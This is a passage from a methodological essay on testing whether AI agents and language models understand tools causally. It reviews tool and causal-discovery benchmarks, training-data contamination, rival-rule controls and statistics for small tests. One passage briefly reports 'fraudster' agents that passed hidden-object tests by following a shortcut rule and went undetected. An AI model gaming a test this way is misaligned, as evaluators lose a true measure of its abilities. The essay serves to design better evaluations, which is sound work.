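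First, ChatGPT-5.2 looks at an image of the original tool and suggests features that might matter. Software then intervenes on these features one at a time by editing a 3D model of the hockey stick, and the robot attempts the task in a simulator with each altered stick. The shaft's length and diameter, the blade's length and angle, and the stick's mass all strongly affected success, while the blade's width and thickness had almost no effect.

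The system next tests combinations of the features that matter to find the range of values that work. To judge a real object, it reshapes the virtual hockey stick to match the object as closely as possible, then checks whether the stick's length, angle and other features fall within those ranges. The robot estimates mass by lifting the object, and stops if the object is too heavy.

Akbulut and colleagues tested three tasks: pulling in an object, scooping sweets out of a bowl, and choosing a platform that a four-legged robot could step on to reach a shelf. If n of the objects worked in practice, a method's score was the share of those n that appeared among its first n choices.

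| Method | Pulling | Scooping | Reaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolAnalogy | 90% | 40% | 67% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 with a photograph | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 with three-dimensional models as well | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| DINOv3, which matches visual features | 50% | 0% | – |
| MAGIC, which also compares local curvature | 50% | 0% | – |
| CoTDet, a vision model that predicts what objects can do | 50% | 0% | 67% |
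| Simulating every candidate from a full model | 100% | 50% | 100% |

ToolAnalogy needs a complete model of only the original tool, while the last method needs one of every candidate, which takes much longer to prepare. ToolAnalogy scored at least as high as every other method, but each task had so few objects that one or two difficult ones can change a score a lot.

The low scores for ChatGPT-5.2 are weak evidence that it didn't understand tools. A crowbar has a suitable shape for pulling in a puck, but it is too heavy for this robot's arm. ToolAnalogy could discover such limits in the simulator, while a photograph doesn't show the crowbar's weight or the arm's strength. An experimenter could test whether the model misunderstood the task by including both numbers in the question.

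ChatGPT-5.2 was much better at suggesting which features mattered. Akbulut and colleagues report that its suggestions missed only about 4% of the causal features when the system combined votes from ten runs. So a model may identify length, angle and mass as relevant without being able to determine whether a particular cane is long enough. This is the opposite of the pattern in CreativityBench, where models often picked the right object but couldn't identify what made it work.

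ToolAnalogy makes a first choice, but its causal knowledge comes from the simulator. It misjudged a toy shoe that bent and a metal spoon with unevenly distributed weight, because the simulator left out these properties. It also couldn't consider friction, which some survey respondents considered important, because friction is hard to estimate without handling the object further.

### When a list counts as a choice

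The most recent models did well in a test from *TOOLDEX* (Elmoghany, Li and colleagues, 2026). The researchers filmed people doing tabletop tasks such as cutting cake, crushing nuts and collecting sand, often with improvised tools. The full collection has 10,853 recordings and 45 tools, and each scene contains four or five tools that the person doesn't use. The test for language and vision models used 180 of the recordings.

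Elmoghany and colleagues asked models to identify every tool that could plausibly do the task, rather than choose one, and counted an answer as correct if any of the listed tools matched the one in the recording. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all scored 80% on this test of tool selection, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 78.1%.

A model that lists more tools is therefore more likely to be right. With six tools on the table, a model guessing at random is right 17% of the time if it names one tool, 50% of the time if it names three, and always if it names all six. The accuracy figure doesn't account for how many tools a model suggested per scene. The 80% shows that the models usually included the demonstrated tool, but it doesn't measure how often that tool would have been their first choice.

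The scoring can also be too strict. Several models suggested crushing nuts with a rolling pin, while the person in the recording used a mortar and pestle. Elmoghany and colleagues present the rolling pin as an example of creative physical reasoning, but a model that suggested nothing else would have scored zero for that scene. Some recordings show the usual tool for the job, so a model could get those scenes right by association.

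A stricter version of the test would ask the model which tool it would try first, and accept as correct any tool that had worked when somebody tried it. If the experimenter also wanted a list, the score should include how many useless tools were on it.

Elmoghany and colleagues also asked models to draw a box around each tool. GPT-6 Astra's boxes overlapped closely with the correct ones, scoring 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.01. The researchers take this as a sign that some models are much better at reasoning about tools than at locating them. Scores so close to zero could also mean that a model gave its coordinates in a different format from the one the scoring program required.

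The planning test, in which models had to draw the path a tool should follow, comes closer to testing whether models understand the mechanism. Gemini Robotics ER, a model for controlling robots, drew a path to the mortar and pestle but left out the repeated grinding that crushes the nuts. It had apparently identified the tool without working out how to use it.

### What a model may have read

Prior exposure is harder to rule out here than in any of the earlier experiments. The Obelisk Team could keep zombies, angels and killer blocks from appearing together because it had generated every training task. Language models learn from an enormous amount of text that people wrote for other purposes, including camping guides, household tips, repair forums and adventure stories that describe improvised tools.

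Take the problem of driving in a nail with a saucepan. A model could have met it in several ways:

- It may have read the question itself, with the answer. Gjerde and colleagues published their problems in February 2025, so models trained after that may have seen them.
- It may have read about the same solution elsewhere, for example in a story about somebody who hammers in tent pegs with a pan.
- It may have learned how such puzzles work, including that the right answer is usually an object nobody associates with the task.
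- It may have read that saucepans are heavy and hard, and that driving in a nail takes a firm blow.

The last kind of exposure does not undermine the test, because an agent has to learn about pans and nails somewhere, and the test is meant to detect whether it can combine these facts to reach a new solution. The other three could produce the right answer without such reasoning. If a model that had read the story would choose the pan as reliably as one that had worked out the solution, the choice does not favor either explanation.

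Outsiders usually can't search the training text of leading models because the companies don't publish it. Even with access, a search for the question's wording would miss the story about tent pegs. The held-out combinations in ToolDex don't solve the problem either. They let researchers train a robot without showing it a certain tool used for a certain job, but a language model may already have read about that job.

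Gjerde and colleagues accept that models have probably encountered the general idea of using familiar objects in unfamiliar ways, but they think better memory can't fully explain the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o. GPT-3.5 usually identified the properties the task required, but it failed to find them in the right object or to set aside that object's normal use. This suggests that GPT-4o was better at applying what it had learned. But the improvement could also come from GPT-4o having been trained on, or having retained, more examples of odd uses, and we can't tell which from its explanations alone.

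Comparing common and rare uses might show whether models rely on memory, but the evidence from this comparison is mixed. In CreativityBench, Qian and colleagues found that models did worse when the intended use was rare, as we would expect if they relied on examples they had read. But the measures of rarity came from the catalogue, not from the training text, and rare uses may simply be harder to work out. In the version with pictures, models did no better on the more natural uses than on the odd ones.

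People have prior exposure too. The adults who chose the saucepan had probably heard of similar tricks, and many had used a shoe or a stone as a hammer. Comparing a model with people can show whether their answers are similar, but not whether either worked out the answer on the spot.

### Changing the question

An experimenter who can't inspect the training text can still change the question so that memory and causal reasoning lead to different answers. Suppose the task is to drive in a small nail and the options are a saucepan, a loaf of bread and a sheet of sandpaper.

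| Version | Answer from a causal model | Answer from remembering that saucepans work | Answer from association with carpentry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron saucepan, fresh loaf | saucepan | saucepan | sandpaper |
| Blue iron "cooking vessel", fresh loaf | saucepan | saucepan | sandpaper |
| Foam saucepan, loaf frozen solid | loaf | saucepan | sandpaper |
| Iron saucepan, fresh loaf, but metal goes soft when it touches metal and bread sets as hard as stone | loaf | saucepan | sandpaper |

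The first version is a fresh item if nobody has published the question before. If the experimenter writes fresh items after the model's training and keeps them private, the model can't have memorized the questions themselves. It may still remember the same solution from somewhere else or be familiar with this kind of puzzle.

The second version changes only surface details, so a model that had memorised the original wording might fail, but one that had memorised the general trick would still choose correctly. Experiments with software tools go further and scramble the tools' names. An everyday object's name conveys much of what the object is like, so an experimenter who removes the name has to describe the shape, weight and material instead.

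In the third version, the change affects how the objects work, so a model that has only learned to say "saucepan" will choose the wrong object. This makes the third version more informative than the first two. It still relies on ordinary facts about foam and ice, so a model doesn't have to accept unfamiliar physical rules. Akbulut and colleagues' simulator could produce many such questions with reliable answers, because it shows which changes make a tool fail and which make no difference.

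Altering the physics, as in the fourth version, best rules out remembered solutions, because relying on text about the real world would lead the model to the wrong object. The model has to combine the new rule with the unstated fact that driving in a nail takes a hard object. If the question also included "use the hardest thing", the model would only need to follow instructions.

Failure under altered physics is harder to interpret, because the model may understand nails but revert to its usual assumptions. Gjerde and colleagues describe an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM all did worse on tasks with altered rules than on the standard versions, although GPT-4's scores fell least. An experimenter can check whether a model has reverted to its usual assumptions by asking it separately what happens when the pan touches the nail. If it answers correctly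 but still chooses the pan, it has understood the new rule but failed to use it.

Asking a model to explain the mechanism makes luck less plausible, since a model that guessed the saucepan is unlikely to explain that the pan's flat, heavy base can deliver a firm blow. It can also show that the model made the right choice for the wrong reason. But a written explanation isn't the independent evidence of causal understanding that Peacocke hoped for, because training text contains explanations as well as solutions. Predictions about a modified tool are harder to recite, so the experimenter can ask whether the saucepan would still work with a foam base, without its lid or with half its weight, and compare the answers with what happens in a simulator or a workshop.

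The timing of the request for reasons matters too. When Gjerde and colleagues told GPT-4o to assess every object before choosing, its score in the first experiment rose by about 11 points, so asking for reasons first can change the choice. If the request comes after the choice, the model may invent a justification. Asking for the choice and the predictions in separate conversations avoids both problems, but it can't show that the knowledge behind the predictions also guided the choice.

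## Software tools whose names or functions are hidden

A programmer can give a software tool any name without changing what it does, whereas it is hard to describe a saucepan without revealing its use. For a language-model agent, a tool is a function that the model can call, such as one that reads a file or looks up the weather. *OpaqueToolsBench* (Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool as having four parts: a name, documentation of its behaviour, a list of parameters (the inputs it takes), and the program itself. The model sees only the first three. It writes a call with the tool's name and inputs, and the system runs the program and adds the result to the model's context.

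A model that needs the contents of a file can pick "read_file" from a list without considering how any of the tools work. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) tested how much models depend on such names. Fifteen models completed an average of 93% of test episodes with familiar names and 32% with random names.

### Removing the documentation in stages

One of the three environments that Hallinan and colleagues built uses simple requests, such as finding the weather or the area of a polygon. Each request comes with about three tools. The researchers gave every tool a generic name and varied the documentation. One version kept the real descriptions, another only the parameter names, and the hardest neither.

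When the tools had real descriptions but no parameter names, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini at first completed no requests because they kept calling tools without inputs. They may often have chosen the right tool, since they could read what each one did, but the score counted only completed requests. A test of first choices should therefore score the choice of tool separately from the inputs.

Hallinan and colleagues then let a second model read the record of each attempt and rewrite the documentation, up to ten times. The success rate in this version rose to 86%, compared with 95% for complete documentation. In the hardest version, GPT-5 reached 80%. When the models had parameter names from the start, trying the tools added almost nothing. Parameter names can reveal a lot about what a tool does. For example, a tool that takes a city and a date is more likely to report the weather than to measure a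 polygon.

In another environment, the model plays chess by choosing which of four tools will suggest its next move. Each tool plays well in one phase of the game and at random in the others, and all four look the same from outside. GPT-5 picked the right tool on 23.5% of turns, about as often as it would have by guessing. It picked correctly on 64% of turns when given accurate documentation, and on 40% when given documentation rewritten from records of play.

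Hallinan and colleagues say that the rewritten documentation captured when to use each tool, but some of it was wrong. It recommended the opening tool especially for endgames, where that tool plays random moves. GPT-5 still made better choices overall with this documentation.

### Random names, failures and changing functions

ScrambleToolBench has 28 tools for maintaining a simulated computer, with names like "fn_3d8a". An agent learns what inputs a tool takes only from the error message after a wrong call. Even the words for success and failure are random, but the tasks are in plain English. In each episode, the agent has to complete five tasks, with up to 100 actions for each.

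Toh and colleagues also made the environment less reliable in three ways. A quarter of the tools swapped names between tasks. Valid calls failed at random 15% of the time. The agent had to finish some tasks within ten steps of a triggering action.

| Condition | Average of 15 models | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar names | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Random names | 32% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
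| Random names that change | 23% | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Random names and failures | 26% | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| Random names and time limits | 19% | 70% | 80% | 5% |
| All of these difficulties | 3% | 0% | 20% | 0% |

When the tools had familiar names, Gemini 3.1 Pro needed about 25 actions for the five tasks. Each task takes at least five actions, so nearly every call was right the first time. When the names were random, it still completed every episode but needed about 81 actions. It used the extra actions to find out what the tools did.

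GPT-5.4 scored low partly because it gave up early. Every time it failed with random names, it ended the episode itself instead of running out of actions.

Changing the tools' names tests whether an agent can reason about what has changed. Suppose it needs the tool that reads files, which it knows as A. It calls A and gets the result of a network test. It remembers that B used to run the network test, so B must now run something else, and it calls B next. Seven tools swap names in a ring, so if the agent keeps following this chain, it finds the file reader after six extra calls. Trying the other names at random takes 14 extra calls on average.

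Toh and colleagues found little sign of this strategy. Gemini 3.1 Pro took the next step in the chain at 11.0% of its opportunities, compared with 10.8% for random choice. Claude Sonnet 5 did slightly better than random, at 14.1% against 10.6%. Both used five to eight times as many extra actions as the strategy should need. That comparison is a little harsh because it assumes an agent has identified all 28 tools before the first change, and these models had typically identified 21 or 22. A notebook that lasted between tasks helped them remember the tools, but Gemini still rarely followed the chain.

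### A tool that the agent has to build

In both of these benchmarks the agent knows that it has tools. *Lomekwi* (Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu, 2026) instead tests whether an agent will discover and build a tool that nobody has mentioned. The agent must open nine to eleven locked doors with a limited number of actions. Each time it examines a door, it finds a random key and one of two to four kinds of shard. It can keep examining doors until it has every key, or it can combine the right two kinds of shard into a machine that produces the key to any door.

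With ten doors, the agent has 47 actions, and collecting all the keys by luck works about 81% of the time. Building the machine is more reliable. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues split the chance of success, S, into parts:

S = C × R × E + G.

C (curiosity) is the chance that the agent ever holds the right shards. R (recognition) is the chance it builds the machine once it holds them. E (efficiency) is the chance it opens all the doors after building the machine. G is the chance it wins without the machine. For example, an agent with C = 0.9, R = 0.4, E = 0.95 and G = 0.4 wins about 74% of the time but builds the machine only 36% of the time.

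Larger models generally opened all the doors more often, but they were less likely to build the machine once they had the parts. Claude Opus 4.8 built it less often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The name "recognition" overstates what R measures, because R also depends on an agent's willingness to try combinations. Random letters stand for the shards, so an agent can't tell by looking which two will combine.

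Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues gave models a long-division problem and between four and 20 tools whose names differed only by a random letter. One tool gave the answer, and the others returned "no result". In the Qwen3.5 family, the smallest model found the working tool 29% of the time and solved 46% of the problems. The largest found the tool only 2% of the time but solved 88% of the problems, as it could do the division itself and rarely tried a tool. When the instructions said that one tool could solve the problem, the largest model found that tool 60% of the time.

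The largest model therefore scored low mostly because it chose not to look, which is reasonable for a model that can already do the division. Its score is weak evidence about whether it understands tools.

### Why the first call is a guess

In the division task, the computer assigns the tools' names at random, so an agent's first call has a 1/n chance of finding the working tool, where n is the number of tools. With 20 tools, an agent with a perfect causal model and an agent that knows nothing each have a 5% chance. By the same argument, an agent in ScrambleToolBench has a 1 in 28 chance of finding a particular tool on its first call.

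Success in these tests depends on exploring, interpreting the results and remembering them. An agent may well build a causal model of the tools along the way, but the benchmarks measure discovery.

When tools have familiar names, an agent can choose correctly without considering how they work. A test of first choices therefore has to remove the familiar labels but leave enough information for the agent to work out what each tool would do.

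The replacement names also need care. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues tested three kinds of label in the game with the doors, running Claude Opus for 40 episodes on each. The model won 26 episodes with single letters and 24 with pronounceable nonsense words, but none with random strings such as "5GOSZE6r", because it lost track of what it was holding. The nonsense words led it to invent a fantasy game, including hints the real game never gave. Short, distinct labels make such failures less likely.

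### Hiding the label but stating the mechanism

Suppose an agent has to free space on a full disk by shrinking a folder of log files, and someone will later need every line in them. The agent has to choose between two tools before it sees any result.

- "compress_logs" copies the first hundred lines of each file into a new file, then erases the original.
- "vek" replaces each repeated passage with a short pointer to the place where it first occurs. A second command puts the passages back.

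An agent that goes by names will choose "compress_logs" and lose most of the data, while one that works out what each tool would do to the files will choose "vek". The descriptions give each tool's mechanism but not its purpose, because if the description of "vek" read "makes files smaller without losing data", the agent could get the right answer by matching those words to the task.

This single choice could also come from other rules, such as "avoid the tool with the familiar name" or "take the tool that can undo its work". The experimenter can tell these possibilities apart by changing the names, the descriptions and the task. In the last two versions below, "vek" still uses pointers and a tool called "tol" keeps the first hundred lines.

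| Version | Causal model | Familiar name | Avoid the familiar name | Take the tool that can undo its work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | vek | compress_logs | vek | vek |
| Descriptions swapped | compress_logs | compress_logs | vek | compress_logs |
| Two nonsense names | vek | no preference | no preference | vek |
| Two nonsense names, and everything after each file's opening summary is private and must go for good | tol | no preference | no preference | vek |

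Prior exposure remains a problem because replacing repeated passages with pointers is a common way to compress files. A model might recognise the method and recall that it loses nothing. To check for this, the experimenter could change the description so that the pointers lead to a separate file, which the tool erases when it finishes. The experimenter could also let the agent use neither tool. A model that only recognised compression would still choose "vek", while one that followed the steps would see that the passages could not be recovered.

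Describing the mechanism in writing also means that the test partly measures reading comprehension. The experimenter could instead show what each tool did to some unrelated files and let the agent infer the mechanism. This is closer to how an animal might learn about a tool by watching, but the experimenter would find it harder to ensure that the examples fit only one mechanism.

An experimenter can measure how much the wording reveals by asking the questions without providing the evidence. Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) did this in *ACED*, testing 17 models on questions about causes and decisions. Without data, the models' accuracy ranged from 38% to 58%. The best model that could collect data scored 94%, although on a smaller set of questions. In the log-file example, the equivalent check is to remove both descriptions. An agent that still preferred the right tool across the different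 versions would be using a clue the experimenter had missed.

### Right answers with the wrong causal graph

Even a well-designed choice test reveals only part of what an agent believes about its tools, so some benchmarks also score the agent's account of what causes what. These benchmarks let the agent collect evidence first, so they don't measure first choices, but they show how much its score for correct answers can differ from its score for a correct causal model.

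*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent measurements of imaginary crystals, such as their temperature and conductivity. A computer generates new causal links and equations for each episode, so the agent can't recall them from training text. In some versions, the agent can also change one crystal's properties and see what happens. The agent then has to predict the frequency of a second crystal, which follows the same laws but has different properties, and state the causal graph it has inferred.

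The graph gets an F1 score, which combines precision (the share of proposed links that are correct) and recall (the share of true links that the agent proposed). *Multi-Agent Causal Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2024) gives the usual formula:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

If the true graph has eight links and an agent proposes nine, four of them correct, its precision is 4/9, its recall is 4/8 and its F1 score is 0.47. GPT-5.2 scored about the same (0.471) on graphs with six variables when it could only observe, yet it answered 92% of the prediction tasks correctly.

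For example, suppose a crystal's frequency is always 1 plus twice its conductivity, and that conductivity and temperature rise together. An agent that sees a conductivity of 5 can predict a frequency of 11 without knowing whether temperature affects conductivity or the other way round. But if someone heats the crystal, the frequency will rise only if temperature affects conductivity.

The agent may have known the direct causes of frequency and been wrong about links that the prediction didn't depend on, so its low graph score doesn't mean that its correct predictions were lucky. But with a score that low, we couldn't rely on the same agent to tell us which property to change. Yang and colleagues found that agents recovered better graphs when they could combine observation with intervention.

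The opposite mismatch can also occur. *Can an LLM agent discover a causal law*, a companion page from the same group, reports that when the equations changed from linear to quadratic, GPT-5-mini's accuracy fell from about 46% to 24%, but its score for the links stayed the same or rose. It still found which properties were connected but could no longer work out the size of the effects.

Agents also tended to stop with about half of their permitted interventions unused. In failed runs, the final hypothesis matched the agent's own data 45.6% of the time, compared with 90.8% in successful runs. Asking the agent to check its hypothesis against its data raised accuracy from 48% to 60% on graphs with four variables.

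### Fixes that work without a correct explanation

Chen and colleagues also tested whether agents could repair a failing system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, and explain what was wrong. Each system has about 25 controls with realistic names, but the computer assigns their causal roles at random, so knowing about greenhouses doesn't help much. The agent can run 15 experiments before it recommends a fix.

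A fix passes if it achieves at least 90% of the best known fix's improvement. The explanation must identify the signal that marks the hidden cause, the misleading correlations, and the direction in which each effective control works. GPT-6 Astra found a working fix for 53% of the systems and passed both tests for 43%. Claude Opus 5.5 passed both for 17%. Across 12 models, only 55% of working fixes came with an explanation that passed.

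The other 45% were not necessarily accidents, since an agent could understand the control it had used and still fail because it left out some of the misleading correlations. But a much simpler program, which ranked the controls by their correlation with the system's output and then tested them, repaired 51% of the systems, almost as many as GPT-6 Astra. It was poor at stating the mechanism. A working fix is therefore weak evidence of a causal model when the agent has had 15 chances to experiment.

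*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) examines whether agents have evidence for their answers. The agent has to identify the direct causes of an outcome when the variables are named with random strings. Suppose a heater warms a room and the warm room melts some ice. Turning up the heater melts more ice, but only by warming the room, so the heater is not a direct cause. To find this out, the agent has to change the heater's setting while holding the room's temperature fixed, and see that this doesn't affect the ice.

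Six models tried the same 15 problems. The two weakest collected enough evidence to settle only 2% and 5% of the possible causes, yet they named exactly the right causes in 13% and 33% of the problems. Scoring only their final answers would have overstated their ability.

Liu and colleagues attribute 94.5% of agents' errors across the benchmark to the choice of experiments, and the rest to how agents interpreted the results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 problems when it received data from experiments that held the other variables fixed, but in only 9 when the experiments let those variables change. Agents that have to find their own evidence may therefore fail even if they could have used good evidence correctly. A test of first choices can avoid this problem by supplying the relevant facts about each tool, as in the example with the log files.

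## How to build the test: controls, rival explanations and sample size

An experimenter who trains the agent can settle many questions in advance that remain open with wild crows, schoolchildren and commercial language models. The agent in our example learned to rake in a green ball with brown wooden sticks. Testing whether it has a causal model of raking takes eight steps, from stating the principle to clearing the agent's memory. Most of the work comes before the agent sees a test room.

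### The principle and the training record

The experimenter first writes down the causal principle as a claim about what would change if someone altered a tool or a room. For raking, the principle might be that an object fetches the ball if it fits through the gap, reaches the ball and keeps its shape well enough to move it. This implies that sawing a stick in half can make it fail but painting it can't, and that a rigid stick will jam in a bent pipe where a springy cable gets through. If the principle doesn't determine which object should work in a new room, the experimenter can't score the agent's choice there.

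The second step is to search the training record for the test's tools and rooms, and for anything similar to them. Similar tools matter because an agent that has raked with a grey plastic tube has little left to work out about a white one. A simple program can check for this by finding the training episode most similar to each test problem and picking the object most like the one that worked there. If it picks the right tool, an agent could also solve that problem by remembering a similar episode. The result depends on how the program measures similarity, so the experimenter should run it several times, comparing episodes by colour, then by shape, then by layout.

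The audit should also confirm that the agent could have learned what the test requires. Length and stiffness must have varied independently in training. To make the bent pipe a held-out combination, the experimenter can let the agent carry rigid and springy objects round corners in other tasks but never let it rake round a corner.

### Rival rules and the problems that expose them

The third step is to write the rival rules as small programs, so that each gives a definite answer to every problem. The experimenter should do this before seeing any of the agent's choices. This prevents the experimenter from quietly dropping an inconvenient rule later, though a sceptic can still invent a longer one.

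The fourth step is to build problems where the rules give a different answer from the causal one. In the four problems below, the ball is always 80 cm away.

| Setting and objects | Causal answer | Longest object | Most rigid object | Most like a practice stick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor: white tube (100 cm), brown rope (150 cm), steel bar (40 cm) | tube | rope | bar | tube |
| Open floor: grey plank (100 cm), blue hose (150 cm), brown stick (60 cm) | plank | hose | plank | stick |
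| Open floor: brown stick (100 cm), springy cable (100 cm), string (150 cm) | stick | string | stick | stick |
| Bent pipe: the same stick, cable and string | cable | string | stick | stick |

The bent-pipe problem is the only one where none of the three rules gives the causal answer. But an agent that avoided anything resembling a practice stick might also choose the cable there, so the experimenter also needs the third problem. The two problems form a matched pair, with the same objects but different right answers, so an agent that always prefers the same object can be right at most once in each pair.

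In *Young children do not require perceptual-motor feedback to solve Aesop's Fable tasks*, Miller, Jelbert and colleagues (2017) used pairs of this kind to test 55 children with the water tube. In one condition, a large ball raised the water enough and a small one didn't. In another, the tube was too narrow for the large balls, so only the small ones worked. A second pair reversed which tube worked, the wide or the narrow one, by changing the starting water level. These are the children's choices in the first trial of each condition.

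| | Chose large objects when they worked | Chose large objects when they didn't fit | Chose the wide tube when it worked | Chose the wide tube when it didn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 5–7 | 76% | 71% | 79% | 62% |
| Ages 8–9 | 95% | 52% | 81% | 38% |

The whole table suggests that the younger children mostly liked large objects and wide tubes, or at least that they hardly adjusted to the change. From the first and third columns alone, they would seem to have understood displacement. The older children did adjust, although they were only at chance when the large balls didn't fit. They may have misjudged the subtle difference in size between ball and tube.

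A test also needs enough of these conflict problems. Burden and colleagues' hidden-object tests for artificial agents included 586 problems in which the food really was out of sight. The fraudsters' rule, "go to where the food was last visible", failed on only one group of 36 problems, where it sent the agent into lava. An agent that followed the rule perfectly would have scored about 94% on the 586, which helps to explain why the fraudsters went undetected. Burden and colleagues suggest giving the small group more weight. An experimenter designing a new test can simply write more problems of that kind.

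### Preferences, perception and handling

The fifth step is to measure which objects the agent prefers when no tool is needed. The agent could earn the same reward for carrying any object to a mat, using the same gripping movement as in the test. Recording what the agent approaches isn't enough, because the crows that dropped mainly solid objects had shown no preference in what they touched first. Choosing the preferred object becomes another rival rule, and the experimenter can check how often that rule agrees with the causal answer.

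An agent may have a preference without acting on it in the test. Before the water task, Miller and colleagues found that 12 children mildly preferred to drop sinking objects, choosing them 143 times out of 240. They trained 17 other children to drop floating ones. Both groups then favoured sinking objects in the water task. The difference between them was not significant, although groups this small could hide a moderate one. The crows' choices did shift with training. This comparison is easier with a learned agent, because the experimenter can reverse the preference in one copy and leave another unchanged.

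The sixth step is to confirm that the agent can perceive and handle every object. To check handling, the experimenter puts only the working tool in the room and sees whether the agent fetches the ball. Burden and colleagues' tests included controls with the same ramps and lava but with the food in plain view, so an agent that failed them clearly had some other difficulty. Checking perception requires a separate task, such as sorting rigid things from limp ones, which the agent has already learned to do with other objects. If stiffness isn't visible, the agent must be able to handle the objects before choosing. In the 2017 experiment, the children loaded the sinking and floating balls themselves, because weight was the one relevant property they couldn't see.

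The format of a question can keep a language model from answering it correctly. Voudouris and colleagues give the example of adding long numbers. Models read text in chunks, and some arithmetic mistakes come from where the chunks begin and end. Splitting the numbers into chunks from right to left can greatly improve the model's answers.

An agent without a causal model can also pass if the setup contains a clue to the right tool. Voudouris and colleagues recall Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do sums but was responding to unconscious signals from its owner. A simulator could provide a similar clue if it always created the working tool first and placed it on the left. Shuffling the positions removes that clue. To check for others, the experimenter can hide the objects' length and stiffness under identical covers. An agent that still chooses well is using some other information.

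### One choice, without the result

In the seventh step, the agent makes one choice per problem and doesn't see the result. The experimenter decides beforehand what counts as a choice, such as lifting an object off the floor, and ends the episode as soon as the agent does it. Training should include episodes that end this way without a score, so that the agent doesn't treat such endings as failures.

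The 2017 experiment with children came close to this. Each child pointed to one of two tubes with the objects already loaded above it. The experimenter turned the tube so that its opaque side faced the child, who then released all the objects at once without seeing the water rise. But the child found out at the end of each trial whether the token was in reach. Since the conditions were mixed, a child's first trial of one condition often followed trials of others, and the child could have learned something useful from them.

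The last step is to reset the agent's memory before each problem, including any notes or transcripts.

### How many problems

Suppose an experimenter skips the matched pairs and writes 20 problems with three tools each. An agent that guesses gets 20/3, or about 6.7, right on average. The probability that it gets at least 12 right is

P(X ≥ 12) = Σ C(20, k) (1/3)ᵏ (2/3)²⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.013, summing over k from 12 to 20.

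A score of 14 out of 20 is even stronger evidence that the agent isn't guessing, since guessing reaches it less than once in a thousand tests. But an agent could also score 14 without a causal model if the rule "take the object most like a practice stick" gives the causal answer on 14 of the problems. In that case, only the other six problems test the causal claim.

Six problems are too few. To beat guessing at the usual 5% significance level, the agent must solve five of them, and an agent that understands raking but makes mistakes on 20% of problems will often solve fewer than five.

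| Conflict problems | Correct choices needed | Chance of reaching this by guessing | Chance for an agent that is right 80% of the time | Chance for an agent that is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 1.8% | 66% | 23% |
| 12 | 8 | 1.9% | 93% | 44% |
| 20 | 11 | 3.8% | over 99% | 76% |

Twenty matched pairs would be a reasonable size for the raking test. That makes 40 problems, 20 where the practice-like object works and 20 where another object does. The experimenter can also count the pairs in which the agent gets both problems right. An agent that guesses does this for one pair in nine, so it averages about two of the 20 and reaches six or more only 2% of the time. An agent that is right 80% of the time averages about 13. Each rival rule needs its own conflict problems, but one problem can test several rules, as the bent pipe does.

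These figures assume that guessing succeeds one time in three, which may be wrong. If one object in each room is obviously useless, an agent can ignore it and guess between the other two. It would get 12 or more of 20 problems right about a quarter of the time, so the experimenter would have to require 15 correct. An agent that wanders at random may also bump into the nearest object more often than the others. If this raised its success rate to 40%, it would reach 12 of 20 in 5.7% of tests. The 2023 version of *The Animal-AI Environment* includes random agents with adjustable behavior, so that researchers can measure the chance level instead of assuming it.

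Margins of error also need care in small tests. The usual formula relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that intervals based on the theorem can fail badly when there are few questions. If an agent gets six out of six right, the formula gives a margin of zero. The Wilson interval, which the paper recommends along with simple Bayesian ones, runs from 61% to 100%. For 12 out of 20, it runs from 39% to 78%.

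An agent will tend to get variations of the same problem right or wrong together, so they should not be counted as independent. If 40 problems are made by recolouring the objects in four rooms, the effective sample size is closer to four than to 40. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* found in simulations that even the usual correction for such clusters was unreliable when there was little data, so it is safer to write rooms that differ in more than colour.

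### How many networks

A network's random seed is the number that sets its starting weights and often the order of its training data. Two agents trained the same way from different seeds can learn different rules. Suppose a training method produces a causal model half the time and the likeness rule the other half. An experimenter who trains one network and tests it 1,000 times on the conflict problems will report a score near either 100% or 0%, with a tiny margin of error, even though the method's average score across seeds is about 50%.

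The uncertainty in an average score comes roughly from three sources:

variance ≈ V(networks)/K + V(problems)/P + V(runs)/(K × P × R),

where K is the number of separately trained networks, P the number of problems, and R the number of runs per network on each problem. More runs shrink only the last term. If the networks' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, this source alone contributes a standard error of 20 points with one network, 9 with five and 5 with 16.

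*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) reports that a network with a built-in symmetry coped with unfamiliar angles in a block-pushing task, while an ordinary network got worse. The first experiment covered 48 tasks but only one trained network of each type, so the difference might have come from a lucky random seed. The researchers then trained five pairs. At the unfamiliar angles, the ordinary networks' error rose by 9.6 degrees on average, with a 95% interval from 6.1 to 13.1, while the error of the networks with built-in symmetry hardly changed. An interval that allows for the small number of pairs would be wider, from about 4.6 to 14.5, but would still exclude zero.

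Training many networks and testing only the best one doesn't solve the problem. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often researchers could prove that a small change to an image would not alter a network's answer. Networks trained from some random seeds did much better than others. With images of handwritten digits, the seeds that did better on one set of images also did better on a second set, with correlations of at least 0.966. With images of frost on Mars, the correlation fell as low as 0.311, so much of the apparent advantage disappeared.

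If all ten networks tested pass the raking test, the Wilson interval for the share of such networks that would pass runs from 72% to 100%. But nobody can train a leading language model ten times just to run a tool test. An experimenter with only one model can test it on many different problems and draw a conclusion about that model, but not about other models trained the same way.

### Trying the test on agents whose workings are known

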